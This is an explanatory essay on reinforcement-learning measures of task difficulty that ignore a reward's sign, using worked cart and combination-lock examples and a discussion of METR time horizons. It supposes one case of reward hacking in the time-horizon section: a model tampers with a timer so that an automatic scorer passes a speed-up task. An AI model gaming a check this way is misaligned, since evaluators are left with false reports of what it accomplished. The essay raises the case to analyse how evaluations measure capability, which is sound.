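# Measures of task difficulty that are the same for a reward and its negation

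## What a reward says, and what it means for a measure to ignore its sign

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. Designers write the reward by hand or train a second model to produce it from human judgements. Either way, the reward defines the task, and an agent that learns well will do whatever earns the most reward, even if nobody wanted the result.

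Some rewards are much harder to optimize than others, and researchers have proposed many measures of this difficulty. Many of these measures are sign-blind, meaning they don't change when the whole reward is multiplied by −1, even though the agent now seeks everything it used to avoid. A sign-sensitive measure can take different values for a reward and its negation. Neither term is standard, and no published work seems to treat the sign-blind measures as one class, so the classification below is new, as are the small derivations and worked examples without a named author.

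Ignoring a reward's sign is mostly harmless in a difficulty measure used to plan a training run, but it matters when people use the measure to judge how much damage a badly written reward could do.

### A task with two rooms

The standard model of a task is the Markov decision process, or MDP. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023), a paper on comparing reward functions, defines an MDP by its states, its actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a distribution over starting states, a reward R for each transition, and a discount rate γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The return of a run is the sum of its rewards, each multiplied by γ once for every step that came before it. J(π; R) is the average return of policy π under reward R, and an optimal policy maximizes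 J.

Many tasks stop after a fixed number of steps H, called the horizon, and don't need the discount. *Hardness in Markov Decision Processes* (Conserva and Rauber, 2022), a survey of difficulty measures, leaves it out for these tasks.

Here is a very small one. A cart starts in a hallway and takes two steps. First it goes left, for a reward of 0, or right, for a reward of 1. Each room has a green and a red button, and the cart presses one. In the left room green pays 5 and red pays 0. In the right room green pays 1 and red pays −2. That makes four possible behaviours:

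| Behaviour | Return under R | Return if every reward rises by 10 | Return under −R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, green | 5 | 25 | −5 |
| Right, green | 2 | 22 | −2 |
| Left, red | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Right, red | −1 | 19 | 1 |

The optimal policy under R goes left and presses green.

### What negation does

A policy's expected return is an average of sums of rewards, so negating the reward negates the expected return: J(π; −R) = −J(π; R). This holds for every policy in every MDP, with or without a discount. The transition probabilities don't depend on the reward, so a given policy produces the same distribution of runs under R and −R, and only the scoring changes.

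The ranking of policies therefore reverses. The highest return under −R is minus the lowest return under R, and the lowest is minus the highest. In the example, the returns run from −1 to 5 under R and from −5 to 1 under −R, so the width of the range is 6 in both cases. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that, once the parts of the reward that cannot affect the ranking are removed, this width is a norm, a measure of size for which multiplying the reward by c multiplies the result by the absolute value of c. Negating the reward is the case c = −1, which leaves the width unchanged.

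Regret is the return a policy gives up compared with the best policy. Dividing it by the width of the range gives normalized regret, which goes from 0 for the best policy to 1 for the worst. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) cites it as the standard measure in recent theory on the dangers of optimizing learned rewards. An agent that perfectly optimizes −R picks the policy with the lowest return under R, so its normalized regret is 1. In the example, that agent goes right and presses red, giving up 6 points. A cart that chose at random would average 1.5 points and give up only 3.5.

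There is an exact account of which changes to a reward leave the ranking of policies alone. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that two rewards rank all policies identically if and only if one can turn the first into the second by some combination of these operations:

- multiplying by a positive constant;
- potential shaping, which assigns a number Φ to each state and adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward;
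- moving reward between the possible next states of an action without changing the action's expected reward.

Multiplying a reward by −1 reverses its ranking of policies, unless every policy earns the same under that reward. This is true even when the rewards are tiny. Skalse and Abate point out that R times 0.001 and R times −0.001 are numerically close but order the policies in opposite ways.

### Adding a constant is a different operation

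Negating rewards is different from subtracting a constant from them, but the two are easy to confuse because both can make positive rewards negative. Alexander and Hutter (2021) distinguish them in *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*. Replacing each reward r with either −r or r − 1 turns rewards between 0 and 1 into punishments between −1 and 0. An agent with perfect knowledge of its environment would generally change its behaviour in the first case but would not in the second.

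When every episode has H steps, adding c to each reward adds cH to every policy's return, as in the table's third column, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. The ranking also stays the same in endless tasks with a discount γ. *Relative Value Learning* (2026) gives a short proof using the Bellman equation, which sets a state's value equal to the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows. If every reward increases by (1 − γ)c and every state's value by c, the equation still holds because (1 − γ)c + γc = c. With γ = 0.9, one extra point per step makes every state worth 10 points more and leaves the differences in value between actions unchanged.

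All this assumes that the agent cannot affect how long the episode lasts. Alexander and Hutter give the counterexample of a slot machine. A player should never walk away from a machine that always pays between 0 and 1 dollars, but should leave at once if it always pays between −1 and 0.

*DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tasks for learning algorithms, contains a minimal version. The agent can move back and forth between two states until time runs out, or move to a third state and end the episode. Every reward is +1 in one variant and −1 in the other. With a limit of ten steps, staying earns 10 in the first variant and leaving immediately earns 1, so the agent should stay. In the second, staying earns −10 and leaving immediately earns −1, so it should leave. Because the first variant's reward is always +1, subtracting 2 from it gives the same result as negating it, so this example doesn't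 show the difference between the two operations. The cart example does, because its episodes always have two steps. Subtracting 2 from each reward lowers every return by 4 and changes no decision, while negation sends the cart to the red button on the right.

Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, attribute the problem with endings to a condition in the theory of shaping. A constant shift by c is potential shaping with the same potential, c/(γ − 1), in every state. But the guarantee for shaping holds only if the potential is 0 in the states where an episode ends, and a nonzero constant potential is not 0 there. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a slightly looser requirement, that whatever is left over at the end must not depend on the agent's actions. A constant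 shift meets this requirement when episodes have a fixed length.

The issue comes up in practice when a system learns its reward from people's preferences. According to *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023), adding a constant to the learned function does not change how well it fits the preference data, so the constant is arbitrary. If episodes vary in length, this constant can determine whether finishing is desirable. One remedy is to treat a finished episode as continuing forever in a final state with reward 0.

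A shift can also affect training even when it leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Müller and Kudenko relate the shift to a learner's initial value estimates. On a 25-by-25 grid with a shaped reward, a learner that started from estimates of 0 converged quickly, while learners that started from −1 or 1 had not converged after 100,000 steps. *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) describes a related effect in PPO, a widely used training algorithm. In a standard implementation, the updates to the policy and to the value estimates share one limit on their size. After giving each its own network and limit, and some retuning, the researchers found that the sign of the rewards was not the main factor in performance. "Sign" there means whether the rewards are above or below zero, which a shift can change without reversing the direction of the reward.

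### Three routes to sign-blindness

The simplest way to make a measure sign-blind is to leave the reward out of its formula. One example is the diameter of an MDP, which is the expected number of steps on the best route between the two states that are hardest to travel between. Conserva and Rauber note that the diameter does not depend on the reward, so replacing the cart's payoffs with any others would leave it unchanged.

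Other measures do use the reward, but only through a symmetric function, one that gives the same output for x and −x. The usual example is variance. Suppose the cart chooses every action by a fair coin flip, so that each of the four behaviours has probability one quarter. The returns then have a mean of 1.5, a variance of 5.25 and an average absolute value of 2. Their entropy, which depends on the probabilities of the different returns but not on their values, is 2 bits. Negating the reward changes the mean to −1.5 and leaves the other three statistics the same, so only the mean is sign-sensitive.

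But a measure can contain a variance and still depend on the sign of the reward. One example is the environmental value norm, which Conserva and Rauber also survey. It is the largest standard deviation, over all states and actions, of the value of the next state. For a fixed policy, negating the reward negates these values and leaves their standard deviation unchanged. However, researchers recommend computing the norm for the *optimal* policy, and negation changes which policy is optimal. Suppose an action leads with equal chance to one of two rooms. The best button gives a reward of 1 in both rooms, and the worst gives 0 in the first and −4 in the second. Under R, the agent presses the best buttons, so both rooms have value 1 and the standard deviation is 0. Under −R, it presses the buttons that were worst under R, so the rooms have values 0 and 4 and the standard deviation is 2.

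The last way a measure can ignore a reward's sign is by describing the worst case over a class of tasks. Theorists often ask how much experience an algorithm needs on the hardest task in a class, and the answer is the same number for every task in that class. If the class contains −R whenever it contains R, both rewards therefore get the same number. Alexander and Hutter impose this condition on the rewards in their framework.

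Conserva and Rauber keep rewards between 0 and 1, so −R usually falls outside their class. But 1 − R falls inside it, and in episodes of H steps a policy's return under 1 − R is H − J(π; R). This is the negated return plus a constant, so 1 − R ranks policies the same way −R does. A worst-case bound for the class therefore covers both a reward and its reversal, though the two tasks may still differ greatly in difficulty. For example, a combination lock, which gives reward only for one long sequence of actions, is hard to learn, but its negation is nearly trivial.

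### Why a sign-blind number leaves the odds alone

Suppose a team worries that somebody slipped a minus sign into the code. The reward the team wants is either the coded reward R or its negation −R. The team computes a sign-blind measure and gets, say, 40. Since the measure has the same value for both, a reading of 40 was exactly as likely on one hypothesis as on the other. This is also true of a noisy estimate, provided the noise does not depend on the sign. Bayes' rule then gives

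odds after = odds before × P(40 | R) / P(40 | −R) = odds before × 1.

If the team started out 99% sure that the sign was right, the chance of a reversed reward is still 1%. Adding more sign-blind measures will not help, because the whole list of results would be the same if the reward were negated.

By contrast, a person might watch two runs of the cart, "left, green" and "right, green", whose coded returns are 5 and 2, and pick the one they prefer. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) sets out the usual model of such noisy choices, in which the probability of choosing a run is proportional to e raised to β times its return. With β = 1, the person picks the first run about 95% of the time if the sign is right and about 5% of the time if it is wrong, a likelihood ratio of e³, or roughly 20. If the person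 picks the *second* run, that single answer lowers the odds that the sign is right from 99 to 1 to about 5 to 1, and raises the chance of a sign error from 1% to about 17%.

The same paper gives a version of the unchanged-odds argument without probabilities. If transforming a reward leaves a quantity computed from it unchanged, that quantity cannot distinguish the original reward from the transformed one, even with infinite data. For a sign-blind measure, negation is one of those transformations.

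The argument compares a reward with its own negation, so a sign-blind number can still be informative about sign errors in general if errors are more common in some kinds of project. For example, if half of a company's rewards are simple, with a sign error in 0.2% of them, and half are complicated, with a sign error in 1.8%, the overall odds of a correct sign are 99 to 1. Learning that a reward is complicated lowers them to about 55 to 1. The number helps only to identify the kind of project, and without the company's record of errors in each kind, it would not change the odds.

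The state of the world can also be evidence about direction. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy describe a grid where the reward is high near one randomly placed cell and low near another. Swapping the two cells negates the reward, and both arrangements are equally probable, so the average reward of every cell is 0. But people have already been steering the state towards the high-reward cell by the time an agent arrives, so the starting position is evidence of which cell that is. With the paper's parameters, deploying no agent has a value of about 7.8, while a trajectory unrelated to human preferences has a value of 0.

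### How hard is it, and is it the right one?

Specification risk is the expected harm from optimizing a reward that differs from what its designers intended. A direction error is a specification error in which the reward, or some part of it, has the wrong sign. Measuring how hard a reward is to optimize does not establish whether it is the right reward, although the expected harm depends on both.

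Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy explain this dependence in an earlier paper, *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026). They distinguish the true reward, which expresses what the designer wants, from the proxy reward that the agent optimizes. Under the conditions they study, random or simple behaviour is safe and the danger comes from competence. For example, a robot running an untrained network falls over and lies there, while a superintelligent robot that maximizes an arbitrary reward rearranges the world to increase that reward. Difficulty therefore affects risk, because an agent that cannot optimize a wrong reward will not increase it much. This helps only if the reward is hard to optimize in the wrong direction, and a measure that ignores sign gives the same value for both directions.

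It is debatable how much weight direction errors deserve. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund and colleagues object to using the worst possible policy as the reference point for catastrophe, because the alignment literature mainly worries about an agent whose goal misses what people care about, rather than one that pursues the exact opposite. They compare this to people cutting down a rainforest, which is terrible for the animals but arguably much better for them than deliberate torture. The objection is fair, and it means that full negation is the extreme of specification risk and probably not a typical case. Still, according to the earlier paper, an agent that maximizes the negated true reward can be expected to do far worse, in typical scenarios, than one that optimizes a reward unrelated to the true one.

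Errors in only part of a reward are easier to imagine, and sign-blindness affects them too. If a programmer reverses only the cart's hallway reward, going right gives −1 instead of 1, and the four returns, in the table's order, become 5, 0, 0 and −3. The cart still goes left and presses green, so the mistake does no harm. If the programmer instead reverses only the button rewards, the returns become −5, 0, 0 and 3. The cart then goes right and presses red, and the regret is the full 6 points. The variance of the returns under random play is 8.25 in both cases, up from 5.25 for the correct reward, because the two faulty rewards are negations of each other.

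## Horizon, diameter and worst-case sample complexity

Several widely used measures of difficulty depend on how a task is laid out and how long it lasts, but not on its reward. The simplest are the number of states S, the number of actions A in each state, and the horizon H. The cart task has three states (the hallway and two rooms), two actions in each, and a horizon of 2. Negating its payoffs changes none of these numbers. Other measures describe how easily an agent can get from one state to another.

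### Getting around

Picture a robot on a track with five stations in a row. At each step it moves one station left or right, and at either end an outward move leaves it where it is. The diameter of this task is 4, the number of steps from one end to the other. Auer, Jaksch and Ortner, in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the measure and defined it as

The diameter D is the expected number of steps needed to get from a state s to a state s′ under the fastest policy for that pair, maximized over all pairs.

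If every move fails half the time and leaves the robot in place, moving one station takes two steps on average, so the diameter rises to 8.

These numbers do not depend on the reward. Suppose the moves always work and the robot earns 1 point for every step it spends at station 5. It should drive there and stay. If it loses 1 point per step there instead, it should stay at any other station. The diameter is 4 in both cases, although a robot that starts at station 1 needs four moves under the first reward and none under its negation.

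This changes when a measure refers to a goal. *When Do Skills Help Reinforcement Learning?* (Li, Poesia and Solar-Lezama, 2024) adapts the diameter to tasks with a single goal state by finding the shortest route to the goal from every other state and taking the length of the longest of these routes. This length is 4 when the goal is at station 5 and 2 when it is at station 3.

The mixing time measures how quickly an agent's starting point stops mattering. If a policy runs for long enough, the probability of finding the agent in each state usually settles to a fixed value. The mixing time is the number of steps until the probabilities are close to those values from every starting state, where "close" conventionally means that no event's probability is off by more than 0.25. On the track, the policy "always go right" has a mixing time of 4. Conserva and Rauber report that theorists use the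 largest mixing time of any policy as the single number for a whole task. This number again doesn't depend on the reward.

Unlike the mixing time over all policies, a quantity with almost the same name depends on the reward and can change when the reward is negated. It is the time an optimal policy takes to bring its average reward within ε of the best possible average, and Auer and colleagues describe two older algorithms that need to know it. On the track, with 1 point per step at station 5 and ε = 0.1, a robot that starts at station 1 earns nothing for four steps and needs 40 steps in total before its average reaches 0.9. Under the negated reward, the worst start is station 5, where the robot loses 1 point before it can leave, and its average gets within 0.1 of zero after 10 steps.

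The covering length is the number of episodes an agent choosing actions at random needs to have at least an even chance of trying every action in every state. In the cart task, each episode ends with one of four equally likely button presses, and an agent that has pressed all four buttons has also gone both ways from the hallway. The chance of having pressed all four is 38% after six episodes and 51% after seven, so the covering length is 7 regardless of the buttons' rewards.

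### Visiting states and choosing well

Conserva and Rauber divide difficulty into visitation complexity, the difficulty of reaching all the states, and estimation complexity, the difficulty of working out a good policy from the data those visits produce. They rate the diameter as very good at capturing visitation complexity but of only limited use for estimation complexity, because it ignores the reward.

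Their experiments on small grid worlds show that the two parts can change in opposite directions. In one experiment, they replaced the agent's chosen action with a random one more and more often. Reaching a chosen state became much harder, and the diameter rose sharply. But estimating values became easier, because outcomes depended less on the agent's choices, and the regret of a well-tuned agent rose less than the diameter. When they made the grid bigger instead, the diameter grew roughly in line with the number of states, while the agent's regret grew faster.

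Measures of estimation complexity generally use the reward. One such measure is based on the sub-optimality gap of an action, which is the return an agent loses by taking that action once and playing optimally afterwards. Small gaps are hard to detect, so the measure sums 1/gap over all the suboptimal actions. In the cart task under R, the gaps are 3 for turning right, 5 for red in the left room and 3 for red in the right room, and the sum is 0.87. Under −R the button gaps are still 5 and 3, but the hallway gap shrinks to 1, because the best run on the left now earns 0 and the best on the right earns 1. The sum becomes 1.53. Conserva and Rauber found this sum a rather poor guide to estimation complexity in practice, but it does distinguish R from −R in this task.

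The diameter cannot capture this, but that doesn't matter for choosing varied test environments, which is one of the ways Conserva and Rauber use it. They picked twenty tasks for each of four settings so that the diameters and environmental value norms varied. The diameter measures how hard it is to visit states, and the environmental value norm measures how hard estimation is.

### The hardest task in a class

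Sample complexity is the amount of experience an algorithm needs to find a good policy. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, measure it as the number of steps an algorithm needs to have at least a 50% chance of returning an optimal policy. For deterministic tasks with horizon H and A actions, they prove that H × ⌈A^H/2⌉ steps are always enough, and that every algorithm needs almost that many on some task.

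The upper bound comes from a very crude algorithm, which tries a random half of the A^H possible action sequences and returns the best one it saw. It tries an optimal sequence with probability at least one half. For the cart, this means trying two of the four behaviours. The same runs work equally well for −R if the algorithm returns the lowest-scoring sequence instead of the highest. For the lower bound, Laidlaw and colleagues use a combination lock, where an algorithm may have to try nearly every sequence before it finds the one that gives the reward.

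These numbers can be very large. For the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, with three actions, the worst case is about 10²⁵ steps, but two standard algorithms solve the game in under 1.5 million. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that the worst-case bound does not depend on the reward. Two other bounds that they tested on 155 tasks, H times the covering length and S × A × H, do not depend on it either. The S × A × H bound holds for an algorithm that explores systematically.

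When outcomes are uncertain, theorists more often bound the total regret, the reward an algorithm loses while it learns. Auer and colleagues give an algorithm whose regret after N steps is at most about D × S × √(A × N), ignoring logarithms. The bound depends on the diameter D because exploring can land an agent in a bad part of the task, from which it needs about D steps to return. If each step's reward is between 0 and 1, the agent loses at most about D points on that detour. The same holds when 1 − r replaces each reward r.

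They also prove that no algorithm can guarantee regret below the order of √(D × S × A × N). Their proof starts with two states, one with reward 0 and the other with reward 1. In the first state, every action has the same small chance of reaching the second, except for one action whose chance is slightly higher. A learner has to test all the actions many times to find it. Replacing r with 1 − r makes the first state the one to stay in, so all the ordinary actions tie for best and the exceptional action is the only mistake. With 100 actions, a learner that picks one at random and always uses it is right 99% of the time. The bound is the same for both rewards, so it doesn't reflect this particular task's change from hard to easy.

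*Episodic Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs* (Darwiche Domingues, Ménard and colleagues, 2020) uses a similar trick for tasks with episodes. An agent waits in a starting state, chooses when to leave, walks down a branching tree and takes a final action. Only one combination of moment, branch and action raises the chance of ending in the rewarded state. The agent must distinguish on the order of H × S × A combinations, which gives a lower bound on regret over K episodes of order √(H³ × S × A × K). *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026), a recent survey, writes the bound in terms of individual steps, N = H × K, so H³ becomes H². Here too, reversing the reward leaves one bad combination among many equally good ones.

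### Does a longer horizon make learning harder?

The H³ factor overstates how much harder long tasks are than short ones, because part of it comes from the scale of the rewards. If each step can give up to 1 point, a 1,000-step episode can give 1,000 points, and an error of 1 point is a far smaller share of the total than in a 10-step episode. To compare tasks of different lengths fairly, theorists scale the rewards so that the total for an episode never exceeds 1. In 2018 Jiang and Agarwal conjectured that even with this scaling, longer tasks would need more episodes, in proportion to H or at least to some power of it. All the algorithms known at the time fitted that pattern.

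Wang, Du and colleagues (2020) disproved the conjecture in *Is Long Horizon Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Short Horizon Reinforcement Learning?*, with an algorithm whose number of episodes grows only with powers of the logarithm of H. Increasing the horizon from 100 steps to 10,000, for example, only doubles its logarithm.

In their proof, they first build a finite list of policies that contains a nearly optimal one for every possible task with the given states and actions. The list is enormous, but the logarithm of its size, which determines how much data the algorithm needs, grows slowly with H. They then estimate the value of every policy on the list without running each one. Once the agent has recorded the outcomes of many visits to a state and action, it can combine those records into simulated episodes for policies it has never tried. It returns to the real environment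 only when the records are likely to run out.

That algorithm needs exponential computing time, and its data requirement grows steeply with the number of states and actions. *Is Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Bandits?* (Zhang, Ji and Du, 2020) gives an algorithm that runs in polynomial time and needs far less data. Its regret over K episodes is of order √(S × A × K) + S² × A, up to logarithmic factors. For large K this matches the best possible rate for contextual bandits, which are single-step tasks. So in the worst case, when K is large enough, planning over a long horizon adds almost nothing to the number of episodes a learner needs.

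This is consistent with the H³ in the older bound. Scaling each episode's total down to 1 divides the regret by H and leaves √(H × S × A × K). The √H remains because Darwiche Domingues and colleagues let the transition probabilities change from step to step, so the learner has H sets of probabilities to learn instead of one. When the probabilities stay fixed, their lower bound has H² in place of H³, and no H is left after scaling.

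Both of the newer results assume that rewards are never negative and add up to at most 1, and reversing a reward within those limits can shrink the differences between outcomes. Suppose an agent can press a button once, at any step, for 1 point. Replacing r with 1 − r makes the total H if it never presses and H − 1 if it does. Dividing by H brings these totals back into range but shrinks the difference between them from 1 to 1/H. An error of 0.1 on the original scale becomes 0.1/H, and since the data requirement grows as the permitted error shrinks, powers of H return to the bound.

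Giving a reward of 1 minus the collected reward at the last step would avoid the shrinking, but that reward would depend on the whole episode, and the theorems apply only to rewards that depend on the current state and action alone. The reversed task, never pressing a button, is still about as easy as tasks get. A worst-case bound automatically covers a reward and its reversal only if the class of tasks contains both at the same scale, and this class sometimes doesn't.

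### Collecting the data before choosing the reward

The clearest case of sign-blindness in this family is an algorithm that explores before anyone has told it what the reward is. Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020), in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, proposed this for projects in which designers keep revising the reward by trial and error and would otherwise have to collect fresh data each time. Their method works as follows:

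1. For each state and each step of the episode, invent a reward that pays 1 for being in that state at that step and 0 otherwise. Train on it with an existing exploration algorithm, and keep the policies that come out.
2. Pick policies from this collection at random, run them, and record the states and actions.
3. Use the records to estimate the probability of each next state after each action.
4. When somebody supplies a reward, compute a good policy for it from the estimated probabilities, without any further contact with the environment.

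Some states are so hard to reach that no policy gets there often. The method can neglect a state at a given step if even the best policy for reaching it succeeds with probability below ε/(2SH²). With S = 100 states, H = 10 steps and ε = 0.1, that threshold is 5 in a million. There are at most S × H pairs of state and step, and each can affect the return by at most H, so neglecting all the pairs below the threshold loses at most ε/2 in expected return. This bound requires every reward to lie between 0 and 1. If a rarely visited state had a reward of −1,000,000, neglecting it would not be safe.

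The number of exploration episodes is at most on the order of H⁵ × S² × A/ε², ignoring logarithms and smaller terms. With high probability, the data are then good enough to find a policy within ε of optimal for *any* number of rewards, even if somebody chooses each reward after seeing the earlier results. Jin and colleagues also prove that any method needs at least on the order of H² × S² × A/ε² episodes. For a reward known in advance, the figure is about H² × S × A/ε², so not knowing the reward adds a factor of S. *Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL* (2022) shows that there is no such penalty in linear MDPs, where rewards and transition probabilities are linear in known features of each state and action.

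For the cart, the exploration data amount to a map: left leads to the left room, right leads to the right room, and each room has two buttons. Replacing each reward r with (r + 2)/7 fits the cart's rewards between 0 and 1. The reversed reward is then (5 − r)/7, which is 1 minus the rescaled original. Planning with the original reward sends the cart left to press green, while planning with the reversed reward sends it right to press red. Both plans use the same data and have the same guarantee that the policy will be within ε of optimal for the reward supplied.

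Sign-blindness is useful here because a team that finds a sign error in its reward can correct it and plan again without collecting new data. *Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration* (2020), a follow-up, gives the difficulty of designing rewards as a reason for collecting data before specifying one. But the team can't use the data to find the error, because the agent recorded them without a reward.

The episode count also doesn't measure the damage that exploration can do. The collection of policies in step 1 is meant to visit every state that an agent can reach reasonably often, including states that the designers would want it to avoid. This is harmless in a simulator, but a physical robot could do damage whichever sign its designers later give the reward.

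### Horizons in human working time

For AI agents, "horizon" now often refers to how long a task takes a person. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, publishes a "time horizon" for leading models, and Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains the calculation. People with relevant expertise first do the tasks, which gives a human completion time for each. A model then attempts the same tasks, and METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the predicted chance of success is 50%. A model with a four-hour horizon may need only minutes for a task that takes a person four hours.

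In January, METR (2026) used an enlarged set of tasks to estimate that the horizon had doubled about every 196 days over the whole record and about every 131 days since 2023. In March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at around 12 hours, up from about five for Opus 4.5, released two and a half months earlier. The 95% interval was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model could already do almost everything in the test. In November, METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and some capabilities are still improving exponentially.

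The trend is more robust than the individual horizon estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, redid the analysis with the uncertainty in human times included. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version, but accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. Human time is also an uneven measure of difficulty for a model. Using 228 tasks and 26 models, Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that difficulty hardly changes as human time rises from 2 to 30 minutes, but climbs steadily outside that range. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

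Unlike the diameter, the time horizon can change when the reward is negated. A task and its opposite can take people very different amounts of time. For example, repairing a corrupted database might take a day, while corrupting it might take a few seconds. Measuring the horizon for opposite tasks would require timing people and testing the model again on those tasks, and the result might not be similar.

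But the 50% figure does ignore the sign in a narrower sense. Suppose a model succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of sixteen-hour tasks, and a bug in the scoring program swaps success and failure. The rates become 20%, 50% and 80%, and the curve still crosses 50% at four hours. The bug would be obvious from the curve, because the model would seem to do better on longer tasks, but not from the four-hour figure alone.

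Partial errors in scoring are more likely, and they do change the horizon. For example, a model asked to speed up a program might tamper with the timer instead, and the automatic scorer might pass it. If a third of the successes on four-hour tasks came from tricks like this, the honest success rate there would be 33% rather than 50%. Counting the tricks as failures would cut the horizon from four hours to two, assuming the curve keeps the same steepness. To choose between the two figures, an evaluator has to decide what the task was for, which can't be determined from the completion times.

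A time horizon is therefore evidence of how large a job a model can complete under a given scoring method, but not of whether that method matched what people wanted. Having people judge the finished work gets closer to answering that question. In one part of the November update, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored them. According to Newsroom America, the staff considered none of them useful. Even this result doesn't show whether the models misunderstood the goal or understood it but weren't good enough to meet it.

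The interaction horizon is a limit on how many times an agent may act on its environment in one episode, for example by calling a piece of software. In *Elastic Horizon*, Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026) trained language-model agents under various limits and found that success rises with the limit up to a point and then levels off, while the computation required keeps growing. Their method looks for that point during training by gradually moving the limit towards the length that 90% of recent successful runs stay within, plus a small margin. It had the best success rates among the methods they compared and used up to 25% fewer tokens (the chunks of text a model processes) per training step.

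A step limit is defined without reference to the reward, but the limit at which success levels off depends on the reward. In these experiments, a run scores 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise, including when it runs out of steps. If the scores were swapped, an agent could earn 1 every time by doing nothing until the limit, so its success rate would be 100% at every limit, with no rise to level off. The automatic method would still raise the limit, because every successful run would last exactly as long as the current limit and the margin would make the next limit higher. This would continue until the limit reached the maximum the designers had set.

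## A combination lock and its negation: measures that do change

Negating a reward leaves the horizon, the diameter and many worst-case bounds unchanged, but it can make the task much easier or harder. The combination lock is a clear example of this and a good test for measures that use the reward.

### One code in 1,024

Suppose an agent takes 10 steps and chooses between two actions at each, which gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sequences. One of them, the code, earns a reward of 1 at the end, and all the others earn 0. The agent gets no feedback along the way about whether it has made a mistake.

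If the agent tries sequences in random order without repeating any, the code is equally likely to be at any position in that order, so finding it takes 512.5 tries on average. Under the negated reward, the code earns −1 and every other sequence earns 0, so 1,023 of the 1,024 sequences are optimal and the first try is almost certain to be one of them.

| | Lock | Negated lock |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon | 10 | 10 |
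| States in which the agent chooses | 1,023 | 1,023 |
| Covering length, in episodes | about 7,500 | about 7,500 |
| Average tries to find an optimal sequence | 512.5 | 1.001 |

Negating the reward leaves the first three rows unchanged but reduces the last by a factor of about 500. Negation can therefore change a task's difficulty, so a measure that ignores the reward's sign can be wrong about difficulty, even before anyone uses it to judge risk. For 10 steps and two actions, the worst-case bound is 5,120 steps of experience. That is about right for the lock, but its negation needs only one 10-step episode.

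The lock is an old example. *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* (2018) traces it back at least to Koenig and Simmons, and *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States* (2026) uses it in work on training language models. Versions differ in what the agent can see. In the textbook *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023), a wrong action sends the agent to a separate end state, which reveals the mistake. An agent that remembers its mistakes then needs only 6 tries on average, because it guesses wrong at about half of the 10 steps and each wrong guess uses up one try. The figure of 512.5 therefore depends on the steps revealing nothing. Seeing its mistakes doesn't help an agent that keeps acting at random.

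Difficulty also depends on what counts as success. Suppose the agent knows only that every sequence earns between −1 and 1, and must be certain that it has found the best one. With the original lock, it can stop as soon as it earns 1, which takes 512.5 tries on average. With the negated lock, it never earns more than 0, so it has to try all 1,024 sequences to rule out a reward of 1. Proving that a sequence is the best is therefore harder with the negated lock, even though finding a best sequence is much easier. Most of the measures below are about finding a good policy, not proving that it is the best.

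The asymmetry affects what a sign error would do. For example, the code might be a series of commands that deletes a company's records, which the designers meant to penalize. An untrained agent choosing at random deletes the records in only one run out of 1,024, so it already avoids deleting them almost always. If a sign error turns the penalty into a reward, the agent has to search for the code, but once it finds it, it deletes the records every time. If the designers instead want the agent to enter the code but penalize it by mistake, the trained agent never enters it, which is hardly worse than entering it once in 1,024 runs, as an untrained agent does.

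### Suboptimality gaps

One measure that uses the reward is the sum of 1/gap over all suboptimal actions, where an action's gap is how much reward is lost by choosing it once instead of the best action. Conserva and Rauber credit this measure to Simchowitz and Jamieson.

The reason for using reciprocals is easiest to see in a bandit, a one-step task in which an agent repeatedly picks one of several options, called arms. Rewards are noisy, so the agent needs roughly 1/gap² tries to tell a bad arm from the best one. Each try loses an amount equal to the gap, so the total loss from that arm is about gap × 1/gap² = 1/gap, ignoring constants and logarithms.

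Suppose three arms have average rewards of 0.9, 0.8 and 0. The gaps are 0.1 and 0.9, and the sum is 1/0.1 + 1/0.9 ≈ 11.1. Nearly all of it comes from the small gap between the two good arms, which makes them hard to tell apart. Under the negated reward the averages are −0.9, −0.8 and 0, so the third arm is best by a wide margin. The gaps become 0.9 and 0.8, and the sum falls to about 2.4. The first two arms are still just as close together, but both are now bad, so the agent doesn't need to know which is worse.

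With only two arms, the single gap is the distance between their averages, so negation doesn't change it. This holds only for one-step tasks. The cart has two actions in every state, but negation raises its sum from 0.87 to 1.53 because the best later choices change too.

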